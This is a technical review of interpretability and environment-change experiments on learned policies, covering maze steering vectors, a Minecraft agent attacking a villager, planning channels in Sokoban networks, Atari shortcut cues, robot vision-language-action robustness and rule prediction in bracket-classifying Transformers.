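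The model correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted to. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the model made nearly two fifths fewer errors than that baseline.

All three measurements describe the maze, so anyone could have made the same prediction without looking inside the network. The 82.4% accuracy is a success for watching behaviour and choosing sensible variables, not for interpretability, even though it appears in the same paper as the internal analysis. The predictive model does offer a hint about the mechanism. In a maze with walls, the straight-line distance to the cheese shouldn't matter to an efficient mouse once the number of steps is known, yet dropping it slightly lowered accuracy, from 82.4% to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues suspected that visual closeness to the cheese attracts the mouse,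 though they were cautious about calling this a cause.

The researchers examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 × 16 values each. They picked out by eye 11 channels whose activity followed the cheese around the maze, then tested them with activation patching, which replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, patching should redirect the mouse when the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze and have no effect when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, values from a maze with a different cheese position changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for values from a maze with the same cheese position.

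The gap shows that the channels influence the choice partly through the cheese's position. The 11% shows that they also carry something else, and a second measurement suggests that this other part is substantial. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the network's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
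|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters for the chosen channels and not for the random ones, as the account predicts. But about 70% of the chosen channels' effect remains when the cheese hasn't moved. Mini and colleagues conceded that the cheese's position should matter more if the account were entirely accurate. They suggested that picking channels by eye may have favoured those with a large effect on behaviour in general. Averaging over all squares also dilutes the effect, since on most squares the cheese may make no difference to the best move.

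They also edited the channels directly. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 values to +5.5 often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze, even past real cheese. Targets far from the usual route to the top-right corner were harder to reach, and the mouse sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores cheese.

To measure how well the edits controlled the mouse, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated, for each target square, the geometric mean of the probabilities of taking each correct step on the shortest path there. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, although it could still reach the target by a longer route. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, which means the network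 also carries information about the cheese through routes the study did not find.

Each steering vector worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" as the layer's values with cheese in the maze minus its values without it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and in most of the examples they examined it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it had no noticeable effect. They also built a vector for the corner, and adding that one attracted the mouse to the corner, while subtracting it didn't repel the mouse. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so the vector seems to encode the presence of cheese at a particular location rather than a general desire for cheese.

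### A villager under a tree in Minecraft

VPT (Video PreTraining) is a network with 250 million parameters that plays Minecraft. It learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then from rewards, with a diamond pickaxe as the final objective. It almost always begins by walking to the nearest tree and punching the trunk until it has four logs. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, replaced a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes, standing under the leaves. VPT usually went up to the villager and attacked. In about 30% of episodes it killed him, which takes around 20 punches.

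The interventions that helped to uncover this failure, according to the paper's summary, were changes to the game, and no finding about VPT's internals led to the test. Jucys and colleagues write that they got the idea from a general fact about vision networks, which often recognise objects by features that merely tend to accompany them. They first looked for villagers who happened to be standing under leaves. VPT attacked some of these but stopped when they ran away, so the researchers fenced one in with invisible blocks.

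Examining VPT's internals afterwards gave some support to the idea that it confuses a villager under leaves with a tree. Attribution maps suggested that from a distance VPT responds more to a tree's foliage than to its trunk. Someone who had seen these maps first might well have thought of putting something else under the leaves. A picture of the fifth convolutional layer's activity showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. Neither observation shows what causes VPT to attack the villager. When Jucys and colleagues gave VPT a choice between a real tree and a villager under leaves, the maps showed slightly more weight on the real tree, so the confusion isn't complete.

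The researchers also tried ablation, using a recording of 300 frames in which VPT attacks the villager and then looks up to chop the logs above him. On every frame, they set each of the 8,192 output values of VPT's transformer attention layers to zero in turn. This made a real difference to the probability of attacking only on frames where VPT was already undecided. When the probability was near 0% or 100%, no single value mattered, possibly because many values support the decision together. The same explanation may apply to other null results from ablation.

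The researchers tried to fix this by blocking every attack to which VPT gave a probability below 99%, since the probability is often above 99.99% in front of a real tree. In a preliminary trial, VPT left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe. Then it got stuck trying to dig through grass, because digging uses the same action as attacking and VPT gives it a lower probability. The researchers also used the steering technique from the maze study, subtracting activations for an open field from activations for a tree. Adding three times the difference made VPT punch the air and left it unable to do its usual tasks.

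Jucys and colleagues acknowledge that a few episodes can establish little. On their first try, before they had started recording, they gave VPT enough logs to make a crafting table, and it threw them away and went to look for trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this behavior again.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a character pushes boxes onto targets in a grid of walls and floor. The character can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there for good, and the player has to look ahead. Both 2025 studies examined a DRC, a type of network introduced in 2019. The network's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 channels in each of three layers, and the network updates all three layers three times before each move. Training is model-free, so the network gets no description of how moves change the board and no procedure for searching through them.

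Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read two things from the memory at each square: the direction from which the character would next step onto the square, if it ever would, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The probes did far better than similar probes that received only the board, so the information came from the network's own computation. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels they first traced a shorter route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. The researchers could also make the agent form and carry out a different plan by altering its internal values along the probes' directions. The plans emerged during training together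 with the ability to benefit from extra computation, which is another sign of planning.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan of a separately trained network of the same type from its channels, without probes. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold pieces of the plan. If a "right" channel for boxes is highly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will go right. Some channels cover the next ten or so moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square at different times.

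Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether these 59 "path channels" carry the plan by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous move and letting the network recompute them from the current board. The channels still worked but couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%.

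They then edited the channels to make the agent take a chosen move instead of its own. Editing the channels for box movement worked in 86.3% of cases, against 82.5% with an earlier probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the difference to the probes giving weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

Because the plan is stored in known channels, the researchers could work out how the network builds it by examining the weights that connect those channels. Some weights start short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets. Others extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the pieces meet. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

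Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of this account's predictions on levels unlike those in training. In a 20 × 20 level with a dead end, they forced the value at the blocking wall to be positive. The account implies that the network should then be unable to back out, and the network did produce a plan that ran straight through the wall. The account also explains why the network usually chooses short routes. Training slightly penalised every move, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The network normally chooses the shorter route because its pieces meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes, which shows that its usual choice depends on the shorter route's pieces meeting first.

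The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and it fails on a 16 × 16 level with a long zigzag route. The network extends its plan by passing activity from one square to the next, and over a long route this activity fades. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each square passed on 85% of the activity it received, 20% would be left after 10 squares and less than 1% after 30. Making the connections 1.2 times as strong would raise 85% to 102%, so the activity would no longer fade. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the real extension weights by 1.2, the network solved the zigzag level and similar ones up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

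This repair needed no further training, and it's hard to see how anyone would have thought of it from behaviour alone. The account implies that the weights should be stronger, but evidently not by how much, since the factor that worked depended on the size of the board. The researchers designed the levels to show the effect, so success on them doesn't show how often the network would solve large boards in general. The network's final stage also accepts only 10 × 10 boards. On larger ones, the researchers replaced it with a small readout that picks the same move as the original 77.9% of the time, so the agent that solved the 40 × 40 level was not exactly the trained one.

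### What a single network can show

A single network can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how common it is among networks trained the same way. Before 2025 it was an open question whether model-free training could produce internal planning at all, and one clear example settles it. Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat", since another VPT, trained from different random starting values, might leave the villager alone. They also briefly tried STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that follows written instructions. When told to chop trees, it spent several minutes demolishing a village house. That suggests a wider problem, but STEVE-1 inherits much of its training from VPT, so it is hardly an independent case.

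Mini and colleagues repeated their behavioural analysis of the maze network on 12 more networks, trained with the cheese in regions of other sizes. The same distances mostly affected the mouse's choice in the same direction. This supports the account of when the mouse prefers the cheese, but it doesn't show whether those networks also have cheese-tracking channels like the 11 found in the original network.

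Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension weights and competition between directions in four other Sokoban networks with different random starts, bringing the total to five out of five. If a share *p* of all networks trained this way had the mechanism, the chance of finding it in all five would be *p*⁵, which is 5% when *p* is 0.55. Five successes therefore make it likely that most such networks work this way, though a sizeable minority may not. By the same standard, a single success is compatible with any share above 5%.

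How widely a finding applies within one network depends on the method. Patching and ablation show what happens only on the tested inputs. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that an analysis of the weights applies to every input, including new boards, because the weights are always the same. But they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, so their analysis doesn't cover what those channels do on an unusual board.

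Retraining or updating a network may change the mechanism, and then researchers have to repeat the analysis. Jucys and colleagues doubt that manual analysis can keep up with models that change often. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels of their four extra networks automatically, by measuring how well each channel predicted later moves. That was feasible because they already knew from the first network what to look for.

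## Experiments that change the environment to reveal what a policy depends on

Researchers can also learn what a policy depends on by changing one thing in its environment and watching what it does, without inspecting or altering the network. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

### How the experiments work

Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up a mug, and every mug in training was red. A researcher wants to know whether the arm finds the mug by its colour. The experiment has four steps:

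1. Name a candidate cue, here the colour red.
2. Keep everything else the same, including the mug's shape and position, the lighting, the camera and the instruction.
3. Change the cue by swapping the red mug for a blue one of the same make.
4. Run the policy many times with each mug and compare its actions or its success rate.

If the arm succeeds in 90 of 100 trials with the red mug and 20 of 100 with the blue one, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Only the colour differed, so the arm relies on it, and we can conclude this without examining the arm's network.

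Comparing actions often reveals more than comparing success rates. If the arm reaches for a red plate when the mug is blue, it is following the colour. If it stops, the researcher learns that the colour matters but not how.

In practice, a change rarely affects only the feature being tested. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, use the term "fat-hand" for a change that accidentally alters other relevant things. For example, moving a game character also changes its distance from every enemy. A change can also make the task harder, in which case a lower score is only weak evidence that the policy depended on the changed feature. A null result is ambiguous too, as with ablation, because an arm that can use either colour or shape may pass when each is changed separately and fail only when both change.

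The biggest limitation is that these experiments test only the cues someone thought to vary. A researcher who changes the mug's colour, shape and position may never discover that the policy depends on the coaster underneath.

### Testing explanations based on heat maps

Atrey and colleagues used such experiments to check explanations drawn from saliency maps, the heat maps that attribution methods produce. They first collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used these maps to explain game-playing agents. Forty of the claims offered a reason for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. In one of those three cases, the maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions in the maze. The researchers put an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it.

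Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses they had formed by watching saliency maps while agents played. They used versions of two Atari games, Breakout and Amidar, in which an experimenter can set the position of every object.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball destroy many bricks from behind. The maps highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers slid the whole wall sideways. Instead, it weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right, so the highlighting depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

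In the maze game Amidar, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's brightness on the maps and its distance from the player. Nearby enemies had seemed brighter, which suggested that the agent was monitoring threats. Moving the enemies closer or further away also made almost no difference to their brightness, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04 for one type of map.

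The remaining hypothesis was that the agent used Amidar's score display to keep its place in a memorised route. The display was often as bright on the maps as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the displayed number every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. These changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died earlier, but the display's brightness on the maps hardly changed.

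None of the three hypotheses held up as an explanation, although the one about the score was partly right. The agent does depend on the score, which should be irrelevant to playing well. The maps couldn't show how, since they looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly.

In the other two tests, the researchers compared saliency maps before and after the change, not the agent's moves. The agent might still aim at tunnels or avoid nearby enemies, but the maps are not good evidence that it does. Three hypotheses about two agents are also too few to show how often such explanations fail in general. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

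### The Pong agent that watches its opponent

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) shows that agents can learn to play Pong by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

Agents called SCoBots make decisions using quantities that people can read. One stage lists the objects on the screen with their positions, and the next computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these numbers, and an algorithm then turns the network into a decision tree. In Pong, the tree chose moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

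This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both positions every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

To confirm what the tree suggested, the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks trained on the same game fell to about the level of random play. The deep networks failed even though their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed to indicate sensible play.

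The networks had never seen a screen with only one paddle, so hiding the opponent's paddle might have made them fail simply because the screen looked strange. Another version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball, so its position no longer shows where the ball is going. A player who watches the ball should find this version no harder than the original.

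Delfosse and colleagues also showed that an agent can play well without seeing the opponent. They removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots, which could play both the original game and the version with the invisible paddle.

### Agents that fail at easier games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the idea to many other Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so they changed values in the games' memory while they ran. To freeze the Pong opponent, for example, they read the ball's horizontal speed, and whenever the ball was moving towards the agent they overwrote the opponent's position with its previous one. They made more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

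Most of the variations are meant to make the game easier, or at least no harder. If an agent does worse on an easier game, added difficulty can't be the reason. To check that the altered games were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

The table shows some scores before and after the change. PPO and IMPALA are common training algorithms. Every agent was trained only on the original games.

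| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
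| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Raw scores are hard to compare across games, so Blüml and colleagues also calculated how much of an agent's advantage over random play was lost or gained:

change = (advantage in the altered game − advantage in the original) / advantage in the original.

A random player scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's advantage over random play therefore fell 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6. IMPALA's advantage fell 10%, while people's rose 55%. Across the 15 games in the comparison with people, IMPALA lost more than half its advantage on ten, and the other deep agents did even worse. People improved on 13 games, did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man.

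The comparison with people concerns adaptation to a change rather than overall skill. PPO still played about as well as the human beginners after losing most of its advantage at Pong. The human players all played the altered game last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

A drop in score shows that something in the altered part of the game mattered to the agent, but not necessarily what. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, PPO did badly when all the cars stopped, but its score rose from 31 to 39 in a version that stops the cars at the edge. IMPALA did the opposite, scoring 35 when all the cars stopped and 11 in the version with the cars at the edge. "Relies on moving cars" is therefore too simple a description of either agent, and the scores alone don't provide a better one.

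Agents can also fail for different reasons in different games. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues had already noticed that punching monkeys earns more points. Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch, which probably explains why they score almost nothing once the monkeys are gone. Here the reward itself favoured punching over the rescue, whereas in Pong the agents had picked up a misleading cue.

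Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped well with colour changes, as expected, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops. An exception was Pong with a frozen opponent, where the scores of PPO agents that saw images of the objects without the background fell only from 18 to 12. But these agents trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so the images may not be the only reason for the difference.

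### Causal confusion in imitation learning

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan and colleagues, 2019) had already identified misleading cues of this kind in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, and called the problem causal misidentification. The best-known example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the braking go together almost perfectly, so a policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. A policy that can't see the dashboard drives better despite having less information, because it has to use what is happening on the road, such as a pedestrian stepping out.

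Testing the policy on more recordings won't reveal the mistake, because the light predicts braking there too. But when the policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy is already braking, so a policy that waits for the light never starts to brake. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the general pattern, in which such policies make few errors on recorded data but perform poorly when they act.

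The misleading cue can also be the policy's own previous action, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) explains. Policies that see several past frames can often infer the driver's previous action and repeat it. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera records ten frames a second and the driver presses or releases the brake once every ten seconds. Copying the previous action is then right on 99 frames out of 100 and wrong only on the frame where the driver reacts to something.

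A direct test is to switch the brake light on or off while the road stays the same. Both the 2019 and 2023 papers build such interventions into training. De Haan and colleagues train a policy that can work with any subset of the features as the possible causes of the expert's actions, then run it in the environment to find the right subset. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so ten features give 1,024. They tested this method only in simplified settings meant to mimic realistic ones.

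Pfrommer and colleagues change only the system's starting state and use the results to decide which features to hide from the policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that the expert used. They test it on two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a small arm to a target.

### Robot policies that follow written instructions

More recent robot policies take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Researchers call them vision-language-action models, or VLAs, and usually build them by training a model that already handles images and text on recordings of robots. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests how they cope with seven types of change in simulated tasks:

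- objects added to the scene, or the target moved
- a different position, angle or field of view for the main camera
- a different starting position for the robot arm
- a reworded instruction
- different lighting
- different textures on the table and background
- blur and other noise in the images

The effects of changing the environment vary widely. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives results for w²VLA, a policy with a planner that interprets the instruction and a separate part that controls the arm.

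| Change | Tasks completed | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | |
| Reworded instruction | 88.6% | 0 |
| Image noise | 88.1% | 0.5 |
| Background | 87.5% | 1.1 |
| Lighting | 87.0% | 1.6 |
| Object layout | 67.3% | 21.3 |
| Camera | 9.8% | 78.8 |

The small losses from noise, background and lighting suggest that w²VLA doesn't depend much on fine detail or surface appearance. Some other VLAs depend on them more, since π₀ lost 14.8 points with noise and OpenVLA-OFT lost 20.4.

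The camera result is not unusual. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) reports that camera changes in the LIBERO-Plus tests could cut success from over 90% to below 30%. It explains that these policies work directly from 2D images, with no information about where the camera is, and overfit to the views they saw in training. An object's position in the image is a good guide to where the arm should go as long as the camera stays fixed, but once the camera moves, the same image position corresponds to a different place on the table.

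Moving the camera changes the size, angle and position of everything in view, so the camera test doesn't show which of these the policy was using. The layout test also mixes different changes, including moved targets and added objects. A policy that repeats a memorised movement will miss a moved target but may be unaffected by an extra object, while an easily distracted policy may reach the moved target but fail when an object is added. The 2026 paper attributes w²VLA's loss to its limited ability to adapt its movements to unfamiliar placements. Reporting success rates separately for moved targets and added objects would test that explanation better.

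A policy can be unaffected by reworded instructions because it ignores instructions entirely. In w²VLA's case, another explanation is that the planner handles the different wordings before they reach the part that controls the arm. To find out whether any policy uses its instructions, researchers have to change their meaning, for instance by asking for a different object in the same scene, and see whether the arm goes somewhere else.

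Other policies depend on the exact words. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) replaced "pick" with verbs such as "grab", "retrieve" and "lift". Success fell for both an ordinary policy and the paper's own version, but it fell less for the paper's version.

Holding everything else fixed can also mislead if the policy can get the same information from another source. Many robot arms have a second camera on the wrist, and its view stays the same when the main camera is moved. A policy might keep working after the move just because it can use the wrist camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore blocks the wrist camera during both training and testing. This shows more clearly what the main camera contributes, but the success rates can't be compared with those from the standard test.

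### Using these tests with internal explanations

An explanation of a network's internals usually implies something about its behaviour, and changing the environment can test this. The saliency maps for Pong, for example, were compatible with an agent that follows the ball and with one that follows the opponent's paddle. Freezing the paddle distinguishes them, because it should harm only the agent that follows the paddle. To make such tests possible, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects a saliency map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should result.

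Passing a test like this supports only part of an explanation. The PPO policy's collapse when the opponent freezes is good evidence that the policy uses the opponent's movements, but many internal mechanisms could use them. Activation patching or ablation is still needed to find out which one the network has.

Internal explanations also help researchers choose what to change. The seven types of change in LIBERO-Plus form 21 pairs, and each type has many possible settings, so nobody can test every combination. Testing one change at a time is manageable, but it misses a policy's dependence on a cue when the policy can use another cue instead. If a probe or a decision tree suggests that a policy uses both colour and shape, a researcher knows to change the two together.

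An explanation of one policy can be used to design a test for another. In Pong, the readable tree described only the SCoBots, and the deep networks had no such tree. But the deep networks had trained on the same game, where the same shortcut was available, and the test based on the SCoBots' tree revealed that they relied on it too.

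## Experiments on many networks that predict which rule each will follow on new data

The deep networks that played Pong relied on the same shortcut as the SCoBots, but training on the same data doesn't always produce the same policy. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) compared copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random elements of their training. The copies had similar scores on ordinary test data but behaved very differently from one another on unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

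Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Linear connectivity reveals generalization strategies*, looked for traces of such differences in the networks' weights. They took pairs of text classifiers and tested networks made by blending the weights of each pair. Some blends worked as well as the originals, and others much worse. Classifiers that blended well with each other tended to use the same strategy on unfamiliar sentences.

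In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's internal values on familiar inputs can predict which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones. They trained hundreds of small networks to check such predictions across a population.

### Brackets that fit two rules

Each network reads a string of brackets and labels it true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nested rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

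| Example | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Training |
| `())())` | False | False | Training |
| `())(()` | True | False | OOD test only |

The training set had 200,000 distinct strings of up to 40 brackets, half of them labeled true, and each network trained on the set for five epochs. The OOD test had 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Li and colleagues scored the answers by the nested rule. A network that follows this rule perfectly gets 100% and one that follows the equal-count rule perfectly gets 0%, so a score of 0% doesn't indicate a failure to learn.

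The researchers trained 270 Transformers with between 53,000 and 153,000 weights. Each had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. The researchers also used three strengths of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. They trained 15 networks for each combination of settings, using five sets of random starting weights and three random orders of the data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds.

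### A heuristic that appears only on new data

Li and colleagues plotted the networks so that those with similar answers on the OOD test were close together, and saw three clusters. The networks in one cluster followed the equal-count rule, and those in another leaned towards the nested rule. The third cluster contained 18 networks that answered true if the first bracket was an opening one and false otherwise.

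Li and colleagues conclude that rule-following falls into distinct categories, but the scores look less clearly divided. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, but only three rejected every OOD string. More than half the networks scored above 0% but below 90%, and scores varied especially widely among the three-layer networks. Networks described as following the nested rule often only lean towards it.

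The first-symbol heuristic would get about 75% of the familiar strings right, because every true string and half the false ones start with an opening bracket. The 18 networks scored at least 99% on those strings, so they must have been using something better there. On the OOD strings they used the heuristic instead and scored about 55%, roughly the share of those strings that start with a closing bracket. Testing the networks only on familiar strings would not have revealed the heuristic.

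Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit, a mechanism that was useful early in training but that the network later learned to suppress on familiar data. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which may remove mechanisms that no longer help. Many other one-layer networks also seemed to use the heuristic for a while before settling on equal counts. But the researchers could check individual answers at only five saved points in training, and they did not isolate the circuit.

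Depth and weight decay had the largest effects on which rule a network learned. One-layer networks never learned the nested rule, two-layer networks usually leaned towards it, and three-layer networks could lean towards either rule. Weight decay made the equal-count rule more common in networks with one or three layers and the nested rule more common in those with two, so it did not consistently favour one rule as the simpler one. Chance also mattered, and in the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data moved the OOD score by more than 90 percentage points.

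The training data can also affect the outcome. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), some models learned an abstract rule from data in which particular tokens always filled particular roles. When the researchers reversed those pairings, models trained with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed, while those trained with a larger vocabulary still followed the rule.

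### Attention that tracks nesting

To predict which rule each bracket network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on familiar strings. The network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they recorded how much each head attended to each bracket from that marker.

A bracket is a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In `())(()`, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, so only the third bracket is a violation. Suppose a head gives that bracket 0.5 of its attention and each of the others 0.1. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 then separates the violation from the rest, so the head counts as tracking violations on this string. A head that gives every violation less attention than every other bracket also counts, because its pattern carries the same information.

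A hierarchical head is one that tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. Among familiar strings, only false ones can contain violations, so the measurement never uses a properly nested string. Almost all the hierarchical heads belonged to one of two types:

- A **violation-detecting head** gives more attention to violations whatever the string.
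- A **sign-matching head** favours violations if the last bracket is a violation, and favours the other brackets if it isn't.

Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both. No network had a hierarchical head in its first layer, which may explain why one-layer networks never learned the nested rule.

### How well the heads predict the rule

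The simplest prediction is that a network with at least one hierarchical head will follow the nested rule on new strings. Li and colleagues tested this on the 180 networks with two or three layers, counting a network as nested if it scored above 50% on the OOD test. Of the networks with such a head, 96% were nested. But only 68% of the nested networks had one, so lacking a hierarchical head predicts a network's rule much less reliably than having one.

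They also compared three predictors on networks not used to fit them. The first was whether the network had a hierarchical head. The second was a statistical model given 15 general measures of attention, such as the largest weight and the share on the end of the string, but no information about nesting. The third used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). The table shows each predictor's AUROC for identifying networks in the nested cluster.

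| Predictor | Random split of all 270 networks | Networks from a combination of depth and weight decay left out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random split, the training settings predicted a network's rule better than its internals did. The split also included the one-layer networks, which are easy to classify because they have no hierarchical heads and never learn the nested rule.

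In the other column, networks held out together all have the same depth and weight decay, so the training settings can distinguish them only by their number of heads, which had no significant effect. A score close to 0.5 from the training settings was therefore almost inevitable. The comparison is still useful because it shows that attention can distinguish, to a modest degree (AUROC 0.73), networks that trained in nearly the same way and turned out differently by chance.

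The general statistics predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so the idea of nesting did not make the predictions more accurate. Its advantage is that a researcher could think of it without knowing how any network behaves on OOD strings, whereas the statistical model has to learn from other networks whose OOD behaviour is already known.

### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 six-layer networks that turn statements into questions. Each has about 19 million weights, and they differ essentially only in their random seeds. Given the statement "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", for example, a network should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule).

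For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," the hierarchical rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All the networks were perfect on the familiar sentences, but their outputs differed on sentences like this one.

Here the predictive pattern was a head in one of the first three layers that, in at least 80% of familiar sentences, puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those (about 45) mostly followed the hierarchical rule on new sentences. Of all the networks that mostly followed the rule, 85% had the head, which implies that about 8 of the 20 networks without the head also followed it.

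This difference is clear, but it only weakly predicts which rule a network will follow. Predicting from the head would have been right about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for predicting the hierarchical rule for every network. On held-out networks, the AUROC was 0.76 for the head and 0.72 for the general attention statistics.

Li and colleagues call these "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" heads, but the familiar sentences can't show that the heads detect the main auxiliary. In all of those sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that detected the first one would pass the same test. The neuron that might detect either doctors or men has the same ambiguity. This ambiguity may be why about 14 networks had the head and still followed the linear rule.

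### Heads that predict a rule without supporting it

If the hierarchical heads carry out the nested rule, removing their attention patterns should weaken it. Li and colleagues tested this in the bracket networks by making every head attend equally to all the tokens it could see. A network can in principle still check nesting after this change. At each bracket, one layer can average over the tokens so far to detect whether closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and the next layer can average those results to detect whether they ever did.

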